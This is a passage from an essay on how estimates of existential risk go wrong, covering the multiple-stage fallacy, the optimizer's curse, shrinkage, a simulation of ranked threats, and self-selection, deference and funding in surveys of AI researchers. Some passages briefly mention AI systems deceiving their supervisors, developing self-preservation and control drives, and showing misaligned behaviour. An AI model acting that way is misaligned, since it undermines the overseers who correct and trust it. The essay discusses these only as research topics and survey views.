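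Multiplying is correct only if the probability of each stage assumes that Trump has passed all the earlier ones. Passing them would be evidence that he was a stronger candidate than he had seemed. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a candidate is strong, with a 95 per cent chance of passing each stage, and a 90 per cent chance that he is weak, with a 45 per cent chance at each. Before the race begins, he has a 50 per cent chance of passing any particular stage. But his chance of passing all six is

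$$0.1 \times 0.95^6 + 0.9 \times 0.45^6 \approx 0.081$$

or about 8 per cent, five times the answer from multiplying the 50 per cents. If he gets through the first four stages, he has a 68 per cent chance of passing the last two, compared with 25 per cent on Silver's method. Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2 per cent was too low in advance, since unlikely things sometimes happen. Yudkowsky's criticism is about the later stages.

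Jeff Kaufman, a blogger whose own estimate Yudkowsky had criticised, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation of why multiplying the probabilities of many stages can give too low an estimate in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*. Even people who know they should use conditional probabilities find it hard to raise their estimate for a later stage enough when they have only imagined success at the earlier ones. People are also reluctant to give a stage a probability as high as 99 per cent, and they may list a stage as necessary when there is another way round it. If six stages each have a 95 per cent probability, the chance of completing them all is 74 per cent, but a cautious person who gives each stage 70 per cent will get 12 per cent.

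The number of stages alone doesn't show that an estimate is wrong, because multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct answer. People can also err by failing to multiply. A burglar with a 90 per cent chance of picking each of ten unrelated locks has only a 35 per cent chance of opening all ten, which is lower than many people would guess.

The parts of the time of perils hypothesis are related. A civilisation that had learned to cut its risk ten-thousandfold would probably be better than ours at keeping it low. Someone who gives each part a probability of 1 per cent and multiplies, without asking how likely the later parts would be if the earlier ones were true, may therefore underestimate the probability of the whole. Weaker versions of the hypothesis, in which the risk falls a hundredfold and stays low for ten thousand years, also deserve some probability. They are more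 plausible, though they imply less value.

An alarmed forecaster can make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this danger. If someone thinks of ten independent ways for a technology to kill everyone and gives each 5 per cent because that sounds small, the combined probability is 40 per cent. If the right figure for each were 0.1 per cent, the combined probability would be only 1 per cent.

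### When a default stands in for evidence

Suppose a donor has no idea whether 10^16 people will ever live, but puts the probability at 1 per cent because zero would sound dogmatic. If she then gives the same answer for 10^26 people, her expected number of future lives rises from 10^14 to 10^24, although she has learned nothing new. She chose 1 per cent because she didn't know, so she or an adviser distorts the calculation by multiplying by it as though it were based on evidence.

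A sceptic can also use a default probability that ignores a claim's details, but a lower one. If he assigns 10^-15 to any claim that sounds like science fiction, he would have assigned it to some technologies that now exist.

One way to detect a default is to ask about a bolder version of the claim, or about several claims, at most one of which can be true. Someone with evidence should give the bolder version a lower probability, and their probabilities for the incompatible claims shouldn't add up to more than 100 per cent. Another check is to ask again for "1 in X" instead of a percentage, since someone who has worked out a probability should give the same one in either format.

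Using a default probability does no harm if every probability the evidence allows would lead to the same decision. A regulator who would ban an experiment at any risk above one in a million doesn't need to know whether the risk is 1 per cent or 1 in 10,000. But if the risk could just as easily be one in a billion, whether the experiment goes ahead depends on her default.

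## How ranking threats inflates the top estimate

Suppose a funder asks for the probabilities of thirty catastrophes and focuses mostly on the highest estimate. Even if the estimators follow the evidence rather than their hopes or fears, the highest estimate will probably be too high, because overestimating a threat helps it reach the top of the list.

The optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named in *The Optimizer's Curse*, is the tendency of the option with the highest estimate to be overestimated, even when each estimate is unbiased. An unbiased estimate can be badly wrong, but its errors would average out to zero over many repetitions. Picking the highest of several estimates favours those that happened to err upwards, so the true value will on average be lower than the chosen estimate, whatever the motives of the people choosing.

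In the simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and someone estimates the value of each with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1. The estimates might be −0.7, 0.2 and 1.1. Over many repetitions, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so a person who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With 30 options, the average disappointment is about 2, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

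Real differences between the options weaken the curse. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were a fixed distance apart. When that distance equalled the standard deviation of the errors, the best option had the highest estimate 73 per cent of the time, and the average disappointment was 0.54. When the distance was three times as large, the figures were 98 per cent and 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected.

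The top estimate can be inflated even when the top option is the best. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the decision may be sound even though the person choosing expects too much from it. He and two colleagues independently published a paper on the same bias in 2007.

The curse can also make people complacent. Suppose a company compares three plant designs, each with a true 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster, and its engineers' estimates are typically off by a factor of ten in either direction. The lowest of the three estimates will typically be about 1 in 7,000. If the company builds the design that looks safest and publishes that estimate, it will unintentionally understate the danger sevenfold.

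### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing among them. This is called shrinkage, and it moves less reliable estimates further towards the prior.

Estimates of catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude, so it is easiest to do the arithmetic in powers of ten. Let t be the spread of the true risks across threats of a given kind, and s the spread of the errors people make when they estimate them. Both are standard deviations, measured in orders of magnitude. If both follow bell curves on this scale, the estimate should get a weight of

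$$w = \frac{t^2}{t^2 + s^2}$$

and the prior should get the rest. This weight is the shrinkage factor.

Suppose the prior has a median of 10^-7 and somebody estimates one threat's risk at 10^-2, five orders of magnitude higher. If the true risks have a spread of one order of magnitude and the errors a spread of two, w is 1/5, so the posterior median for that threat is 10^-6, one order of magnitude above the prior median. If we swap the two spreads, w is 4/5 and the posterior median is 10^-3, four orders above the prior median.

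| Spread of true risks (t) | Spread of errors (s) | Shrinkage factor (w) | Median after shrinkage | Mean after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/5 | 10^-6 | 8 × 10^-6 |
| 2 | 1 | 4/5 | 10^-3 | 8 × 10^-3 |

Expected value depends on the mean, which is higher than the median because the distribution of possible risks is skewed toward high values. If a risk is equally likely to be 10^-5 or 10^-7, the midpoint on a log scale is 10^-6, but the average is about 5 × 10^-6. In the first row of the table, the mean implies about 64,000 expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive. In the second row, it implies about 64 million, close to the 80 million from the unadjusted estimate. Both rows have the same prior median and the same estimate, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from the ratio of the two spreads.

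The mean also depends on how wide the spreads are, even when their ratio stays the same. If t and s are both 1, the median is about 3 × 10^-5 and the mean about 10^-4. If both are 2, the median doesn't change, but the mean rises to about 4 × 10^-3. Someone who is more uncertain about everything can therefore get a higher expected number of deaths.

If all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, shrinkage lowers the top one without changing the order. It can change the order when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter under Muehlhauser's post illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. The first is accurately labeled 50. The labels on the other nine could be wrong by up to 19 in either direction, and the highest of them reads 60. All nine contain 45 coins, so anyone who takes the labels literally picks the box labeled 60 and gets five fewer coins than the first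 box holds.

Shrinkage gives the right answer only if the prior and the spreads are right. For beers or restaurants, people can work them out from thousands of past ratings. *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), a post by a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that this is often unrealistic when funders choose between projects with large and poorly understood uncertainties. For extinction, disagreement between experts gives some idea of s, but nobody has a list of true risks to calculate t from.

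### Karnofsky's case for adjustment

GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky had argued for this type of adjustment in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). He criticised donors who multiply several rough guesses and treat the product as a donation's expected value because it seems as likely to be too low as too high. He didn't mention the optimizer's curse directly, and his argument applies to a single estimate as well as to the highest estimate in a list.

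Karnofsky compares a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one more. The website BeerAdvocate builds this intuition into its rankings by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. Under the same formula, the new restaurant scores 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

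For charities, he proposes a bell-shaped prior over how much good an action does and a bell-shaped error around the estimate. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. The adjusted value is an average of the prior and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). This is the same rule as the shrinkage factor above, applied to the amount of good done.

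Karnofsky thinks this also deals with Pascal's mugging. Suppose the values of the actions open to a person have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The mugger claims that paying him is worth X on this scale, but the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X. The adjusted value is

$$\frac{X}{X^2 + 1}$$

which for large claims is just under 1/X. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 after adjustment, and a claim of 1,000 is worth only about 0.001. By contrast, someone who merely gives the mugger a 0.01 per cent chance of being right values the offer at 0.0001X, and the mugger can make that as large as he likes.

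This works because the error grows along with the claim. If the error had a fixed standard deviation of 10, a claim of 1,000 would be worth about 10, and the mugger could again win by raising his offer. Assuming that the error grows is reasonable when a stranger makes up a number, but less obviously so for a catastrophe whose probability people have studied separately from the number of lives at stake.

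Toby Ord agreed in the comments with adjusting estimates towards a prior. If someone scores 150 on one IQ test, we should expect a lower score on the next. He also cited the paper on collider risks that he wrote with Hillerbrand and Sandberg, which adjusts estimates for the chance that an argument is wrong. Karnofsky objected to the paper's assumption of a 90 per cent chance that its own argument was flawed, because people choose such discounts without working out how weak the estimate is or how far it lies from the prior. Ord responded that a bell curve was the wrong prior for the paper's case and for Pascal's mugger, even on a scale of powers of ten.

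Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the prior depends on the assumed spread. He started with a rough estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for $100, and assumed this was at the edge of the top 5 per cent of charities. If the middle 95 per cent of charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, a typical charity saves a life for about $4,500. If they span only one, the figure is about $260.

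Defenders of existential-risk charity objected to the bell curve on similar grounds. Under Karnofsky's prior, an action ten standard deviations above the mean is more than 10^21 times less likely than an average one, so almost no evidence could make it credible. A bell-shaped prior would also have made it almost impossible for vaccination in poor countries to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical charities that aim to save lives in rich ones, yet it seems to do so.

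They proposed a prior with a thicker tail instead. Suppose one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives per million dollars, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. An existential-risk project that claims to belong to the second group starts with odds of a million to one against it. But most of the other charities aren't attempting anything on that scale, so knowing the project's aim rules out nearly all of the comparison group. Good evidence about the threat and the plan could then overcome the remaining odds.

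Karnofsky thinks his adjustment rules out a charity that relies on the size of the payoff and gives no strong argument that it can make a difference. He accepted that it doesn't rule out existential-risk charity in general, so the two sides mainly disagree about how strong the argument has to be.

### A simulation of a hundred threats

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal (2026) simulated the optimizer's curse for a ranking of existential threats. The model is unreviewed, and titotal warns readers not to trust it blindly.

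Each run begins with 100 threats. Their true probabilities follow a power law with an exponent of 2 and a minimum of 10^-7, so a tenth of the threats are riskier than 10^-6 and a hundredth are riskier than 10^-5. An imaginary researcher then estimates each threat's probability, with errors that have a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so about 68 per cent of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. Overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, and the program caps estimates at 100 per cent.

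In one run, the researcher estimated the top threat's probability at 6.64 per cent when it was actually 0.00002 per cent. Over several thousand runs, the median overestimate of the top threat was a factor of 60,000. The factor is 50,000 in the post's title and about 100,000 in a later comparison, but these differences are tiny compared with the uncertainty in the assumptions.

The shrinkage formula helps explain why the overestimate is so large. In powers of ten, the true risks in this model have a standard deviation of only about 0.43, compared with 2 for the errors, so the researcher's ranking is mostly noise. The formula gives the estimate a weight below 0.05, though this is only a rough guide because the true risks follow a power law rather than a bell curve.

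But a funder who accepts the model should calculate expected deaths from the mean true risk, rather than divide the top estimate by 60,000. Given titotal's assumptions, a threat that the researcher puts at 1 per cent has a median true risk of about 1 in 3 million but a mean of about 1 in 85,000, because a few such threats really are dangerous. The mean is still about 850 times lower than the estimate, but it implies about 94,000 expected deaths among people now alive, compared with about 1,300 if the funder divided 1 per cent by 60,000.

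The overestimate depends on the settings, which titotal varied one at a time:

| Change to the settings | Median overestimate of the top threat |
|---|---|
| 10 threats instead of 100 | About 1,000 |
| 1,000 threats instead of 100 | About 1 million |
| Exponent of 4 instead of 2 | Little changed |
| Exponent of 1.5 instead of 2 | Noticeably smaller |
| Errors one order of magnitude wider or narrower | About 100 times larger or smaller |
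| Researcher underestimates all threats by an average factor of 1,000 | Still at least tenfold |

Looking at more threats inflates the top estimate because the researcher has more chances to make a very large mistake. A lower exponent reduces this inflation because it leaves bigger gaps between the most dangerous threats, so an error is less likely to lift a minor threat above a major one. Reducing the errors to one order of magnitude also makes the ranking more useful, since the top-ranked threat is then actually about ten times as dangerous as the one at the top of the noisier rankings.

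A general bias towards high or low estimates affects all threats equally, so it doesn't change which one ranks highest. According to titotal, an average upward bias of a factor of 1,000 could make the top estimate 100 billion times too high. But the typical overestimate should be much lower, because multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would raise it from a factor of 60,000 to 60 million.

Changing several settings together can remove the effect. With few threats, small errors, a low exponent and a strong bias against predicting doom, the researcher can underestimate the top threat. Raising the exponent, the number of threats and the size of the errors to the other extreme produces an overestimate of a trillion.

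### Grounded and speculative threats

In another version, titotal compared two sets of 50 threats. Their true risks came from the same distribution, but the errors in their estimates had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude for the "grounded" threats and two for the "speculative" ones. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times more dangerous than the top grounded one, but the grounded threat was actually four times more dangerous.

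Ord's table lists the risk from artificial intelligence as 1 in 10 and the risk from nuclear war as 1 in 1,000, only a 100-fold difference. So titotal argues that Ord could keep both estimates and still conclude that nuclear war is the greater danger, if he thought the AI figure was much less certain. But titotal doesn't claim that Ord should, because that depends on how confident Ord is in each number.

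Whether the order reverses also depends on whether the two threats share a prior. In the simulation, speculative threats are no more dangerous on average than grounded ones, and we only know less about them. Someone might reasonably think that a technology nobody has built yet is more likely to end humanity than one people have lived with for eighty years. They would then shrink the AI estimate towards a higher prior, and the order might not reverse. Someone who thought most speculative dangers were imaginary would shrink it further than titotal does.

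### Objections to the model

The commenter dan.pandori objected that the choice of settings fully explains the result. Nearly all the true risks in the model lie between 10^-7 and 10^-5, while the errors span about eight orders of magnitude. He thought the range of errors was probably too wide and the range of risks much too narrow, because in his view the most and least worrying existential threats differ by far more than a factor of 100.

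In reply, titotal lowered the exponent to 1.5 and the standard deviation of the errors to 1.5 orders of magnitude. In one run with these settings, the true risks spanned seven orders of magnitude, compared with about four in a typical run, but the researcher still overestimated the top apparent threat by a factor of about 10,000. Over many runs, the median overestimate was more than a factor of 100, enough to turn a true risk of 1 in 1,000 into an estimate of 1 in 10.

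titotal defends the wide errors by pointing to surveys in which the highest and lowest answers to some questions differed by 11 orders of magnitude. That is good evidence that somebody is badly wrong, although a few extreme answers can stretch the range without telling us much about the typical error. Changing the wording of a question can also move people's answers by several orders of magnitude, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it asked the public for odds instead of percentages.

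The assumed distribution of true risks is harder to defend. titotal chose a power law because earthquakes, war deaths and terrorist attacks roughly follow one, usually with an exponent between 2 and 3. But each of those power laws describes large and small events of the same kind, whereas existential threats are different kinds of event. titotal admits this, and says that if the argument is wrong, the power law is the most likely reason.

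With the default settings, a threat has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a true risk above 1 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the 100 threats is that dangerous is about 1 in 1,000. So if the researcher estimates a threat at 10 per cent, this will almost always be a gross overestimate in the simulation, because the settings nearly rule out such risks in advance. The commenter Jack_S made this objection, which is a strong one against anyone who uses the simulation as evidence that the risk from AI is tiny.

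titotal says the minimum of 10^-7 has no effect on the size of the overestimate. That is true while the estimates stay below 100 per cent, but the minimum determines how dangerous the threats really are. titotal chose it so that the highest estimates would come out at around 5 per cent, which makes the simulated list look rather like Ord's. The resemblance therefore isn't independent support for the model.

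Another objection is that a statistical argument shouldn't lower someone's estimate by several orders of magnitude when she has learned nothing new about the threat. titotal replies that she has learned that the threat came top of a noisy ranking. Sensible bidders at an auction make a similar correction by bidding less than they think an item is worth, because winning would mean that everyone else valued it less.

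But shrinking an estimate is a mistake if the estimator has already done so. The simulated researcher reports the truth multiplied by random noise and makes no allowance for how rare large risks are, whereas Ord's figures were his considered judgements and may already include some scepticism about extraordinary claims. If they do, applying the full correction would count that scepticism twice. titotal could find no existential-risk estimate that had been explicitly lowered for lack of evidence. GiveWell, by contrast, cut its estimate for deworming about eightfold because the estimate relied heavily on a single trial. titotal argues that any informal allowance is unlikely to be the right size, though it could be too large or too small.

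The model also leaves out what happens after the researcher ranks the threats. In practice, the top-ranked threat attracts critics and further research, and new evidence can correct an early overestimate. Jack_S cites evidence that arrived after the first warnings: work on AI's ability to help people engineer pandemics, AI's observed hacking abilities and signs of misaligned behaviour. titotal doubts that such evidence can settle the probability of extinction, because no experiment tests it directly. An estimate 50,000 times too high would still be 500 times too high after a hundredfold correction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, few forecasters changed their minds, even though the organisers offered money for persuading others.

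Evidence can bear on the steps that lead to a catastrophe without testing the catastrophe itself. For example, an experiment that shows whether an AI system will deceive its supervisors should raise or lower the risk estimate of anyone who thinks deception is a likely route to disaster.

Jack_S also argues that several people identified the danger from AI independently, often long before anyone ranked or quantified it. If their errors are independent, averaging 25 estimates that each have an error of two orders of magnitude would reduce the error to 0.4 orders of magnitude. But titotal thinks the estimates are not independent, because early researchers who overestimated the risk influenced the people who came later. If all 25 estimates rely on the same mistaken argument, averaging them won't remove the mistake.

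## Who makes the estimates: self-selection, deference and funding

Averaging many estimates also fails when people joined the group because of estimates they already held, like the biologists in the earlier example who went into pandemic defence. To see how large the bias can be, suppose 1,000 scientists each spend a week estimating the chance that a new technology will cause an existential catastrophe, and the true risk is 2 per cent. They all reason honestly, but their answers vary because the evidence is thin.

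| Estimate | Number of people |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 250 |
| 1% | 500 |
| 3% | 150 |
| 7.5% | 80 |
| 20% | 20 |

Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe is 2 per cent, and scientists' estimates of it average exactly that. Suppose also that a scientist changes career to help prevent the catastrophe only if she puts the risk above 5 per cent. A hundred scientists do so, and the average estimate in their new field is 10 per cent, five times the true risk.

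The company that builds the technology recruits from the same thousand people. If only those who put the risk below 2 per cent are willing to work there, it has 750 candidates, and their average estimate is about 0.7 per cent, little more than a third of the true risk. Nobody asks for the views of the 150 people who estimated 3 per cent, which is close to the true risk, and who work on something else.

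The bias in the field depends on how much people give up to join it. If the jobs pay badly and only people with estimates above 10 per cent take them, the field shrinks to 20 people, whose estimates average 20 per cent. If better pay attracts everyone with an estimate above 2 per cent, the field grows to 250 people, whose estimates average 5.8 per cent. The average estimate can therefore fall as a field grows, even if nobody in it changes their mind.

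Self-selection can be strong even when taking part takes only an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, the audience gave AI an average 50.5 per cent chance of causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 averaged 16.2 per cent. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the question and two years of progress in AI.

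### Who finishes the argument

Supporters of an unusual claim often respond to sceptical experts by asking whether they have engaged with the arguments. The economist Philip Trammell argues in a blog post, *But have they engaged with the arguments?*, that agreement among people who have studied a case closely may only reflect who kept studying it. People who find the early steps unconvincing have little reason to read on, so most of those who reach the end will accept the case whether or not it is sound.

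Suppose an argument has five steps, and each takes a month to study. If 60 per cent of the readers who reach each step accept it and the rest give up, 78 out of 1,000 readers will finish, and they can truthfully say that everyone who has studied the whole argument accepts it. If 90 per cent accept each step, 590 readers will finish, and they can say the same thing. To tell the stronger argument from the weaker one, we would need to know how many people gave up, and why.

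*four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about surveys of researchers who work on long-term AI at OpenAI and DeepMind. It compares citing these surveys without a caveat to citing the views of specialists in one branch of philosophy on their own subject. Most philosophers of religion, for example, believe in God, while most other philosophers don't.

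Trammell's point means that agreement among people who finished reading an argument is weak evidence, and that an outsider has to look at the argument itself. It doesn't show that those people are wrong. They may know more because they have studied the subject for years. Only people who find volcanoes interesting become volcanologists, but we would be foolish to ignore their warnings for that reason. Readers can also give up on a sound argument because it is boring or its conclusion sounds strange.

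Volcanologists can check their warnings against eruptions. Specialists in extinction risk have no such feedback, so it is much harder to tell whether they agree because they know more or because the doubters left the field.

### Asking AI researchers

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. About 10 per cent replied. Two-thirds of the 111 respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the survey. The safety researchers' average answers are all exact multiples of one-seventh, so there were probably only seven of them.

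The answers formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control. But the clusters overlapped. Of all respondents, 43 per cent agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

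Field also asked people how well they knew some AI safety terms, including instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had at most heard of it. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, the term for ways of supervising AIs more capable than humans. Of those who knew the term, 15 per cent thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

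Field suggests that some sceptics may doubt the danger because they don't know the research. But the same correlations would appear if people who were already worried had learned the vocabulary and people who found the subject silly had stopped reading. Sceptics could also make a similar complaint about the most worried respondents, who knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

One part of the survey could in principle have separated the effect of knowledge from that of self-selection. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one a news article that didn't mention extinction, and compared their beliefs before and after reading. Because assignment was random, self-selection couldn't explain a difference between the groups. Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people completed this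 stage, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes, so only a very large effect would have shown up.

The research project AI Impacts has run much larger surveys since 2016. It conducted the latest in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a 10 per cent response rate, and analysed 1,580 after removing people they had invited by mistake.

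The main question was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is closer to existential risk than to extinction risk, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it doesn't know how much of the probability respondents assigned to literal extinction. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

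The median doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent, but the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few of them change their answers. When the organisers pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents had answered 10 per cent or more, only just enough to put the median at 10. The response rate also fell from 15 to 10 per cent, so some of the change may come from differences in who replied.

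### Who didn't answer

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) is a summary of the 2023 results by the project's leader, Katja Grace. A reader objected in a comment that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. The difference in response rates would have to be fairly large to matter. If researchers who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they could be 34 per cent of all researchers and still make up 51 per cent of the replies. The median estimate for the whole profession would then be below 10 per cent.

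AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote about the 2023 survey, gives several reasons to doubt that such a difference exists. The invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Respondents were offered money, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. Some groups replied less often, but this didn't always skew the results in the direction critics feared. People who had been undergraduates in Asia replied at 84 per cent of the average rate and tended to give higher estimates of the risk.

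Grace's best evidence is that the median was also 5 per cent among people who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If an influx of worried safety researchers had raised the median, excluding them should have lowered it.

That is convincing in the case of safety researchers, but someone who has never thought about the subject might also decline the survey because guessing about it seems unscientific. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, it is harder to treat 5 per cent as the product of expert knowledge. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, which could mean that thinking about the risk makes people worry, or the reverse. We can't determine which from a survey that asks each person only once.

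The organisers think the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it draws on. This makes it a poor test of whether companies attract people with low estimates. In 2023 the median estimate was at least 5 per cent in both industry and academia. In Field's survey, industry respondents were slightly more inclined than academics to call catastrophic risks overstated (3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale), but there seem to have been only 14 industry respondents, so the gap could easily be chance.

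*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. In AI, such optimism could raise estimates of the risk, since a researcher who expects very powerful systems soon has more to worry about than one who thinks they will never work.

### What the question brings to mind

The wording of a question can affect estimates as much as the choice of respondents. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Answers to the extinction questions have varied less, with medians of 5 or 10 per cent across all versions in 2023. Grace doubts that people who say 5 per cent mean about one in a million, because someone who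 meant that would more naturally enter 0 or 1 per cent.

In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the answers that researchers worry about more immediate social problems. AI Impacts, in defending its own survey, points out that this one had a response rate of only 4 per cent. The two surveys' results are compatible. Someone can put the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent and still name misinformation first because it is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, and 46 per cent about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

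### When estimates are copies

A newcomer to a field who knows little about a risk is often right to adopt the estimate of someone who has studied it. The mistake comes later, when a funder counts the newcomer as a second expert who agrees. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, and their errors are equally large, then n estimates are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred estimates are worth about five, and a million are still worth only five.

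The figure of 10 per cent may have spread partly in this way. Ord gave it in 2020 for an existential catastrophe from AI within a hundred years, and it is also the latest AI Impacts median for extinction or disempowerment at any time. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10 per cent. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC the same week that 10 per cent within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

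The four sources were answering questions about different outcomes over very different periods, so they agree less than they appear to. Hinton was approving a figure, not reporting a calculation. People may choose 10 per cent because it is a familiar way to say that something is unlikely but far too likely to ignore. Figures can also change when they are copied, as when Kent misquoted Ord on nuclear war.

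### Who pays for the research

After people select themselves into a field, funding can filter them again. Suppose the hundred people in the worked example who changed careers depend on one foundation for nearly all their funding. It can afford 20 researchers and prefers those who think the problem most urgent. The 80 who said 7.5 per cent go back to their old jobs, and the average estimate among funded researchers is 20 per cent, ten times the true risk. A company that paid for outside research and preferred applicants with low estimates would push the average down instead.

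Several funders with different views would partly correct for each other. With only one or two funders, researchers also have a reason to keep a low estimate to themselves, even if the funder wouldn't punish them for sharing it. They can't easily find out whether it would without risking their income.

Grace considers whether her surveys might be biased to please funders, and thinks it unlikely. She writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to try to please them. Much of the money also goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that she would skew her results. It doesn't address the possibility that money is easy to find because funders already think the subject is important, in which case people who think it unimportant may never get funding to run a survey.

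### Speaking against an employer

An estimate is more credible as a sincere belief when the person giving it has something to lose. Hubinger's employer sells the technology that he says could kill everyone. Jacob Coxon went further and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with people's lives. He had spent three years on pretraining, the main stage of building a model. Hubinger's job, unlike Coxon's, exists because of the danger, so his high estimate fits his role even if it embarrasses the company.

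This kind of alarm may not embarrass the company much, since some critics see it as marketing for a powerful product. Coxon denied that it was a "marketing stunt". He also said that executives use milder language in the press than in private, which is the opposite of what you would expect if the alarm were marketing. But outsiders can't check what executives say in private.

The non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, SMARTmania's Czech report on the series, notes that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more. He called that absurdly high and said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. So these companies also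 attract people who don't think the technology is safe. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her.

Palisade admits that the twelve interviewees aren't representative. It approached people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Public resignations have the same bias, because an employee who thinks the risk is one in a million has no reason to announce it. The interviews are good evidence that some people inside these companies are sincerely frightened, but they can't show how common that fear is among their colleagues or whether it is justified.

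Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to the claims themselves, telling Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A decade of survival would hardly test an estimate of 10 per cent, or an engineer's estimate of 0.1 per cent. But the people who give either figure could predict which steps would lead to a catastrophe and how soon they would happen, and some of those predictions could be proved wrong before any catastrophe.

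## How errors in the value of risk reduction distort research priorities

Even if every expert correctly agreed that humanity has a 1 in 6 chance of going extinct this century, a funder's estimate of the value of reducing that risk could still be a million times too high, because the value also depends on what humanity would gain by surviving. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that well-known calculations inflate this gain by treating a reduction in one century's risk as permanent, ignoring other risks, or assuming that the future population will be as large as possible. His models cover only extinction, not catastrophes that people survive.

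### One century or all of them

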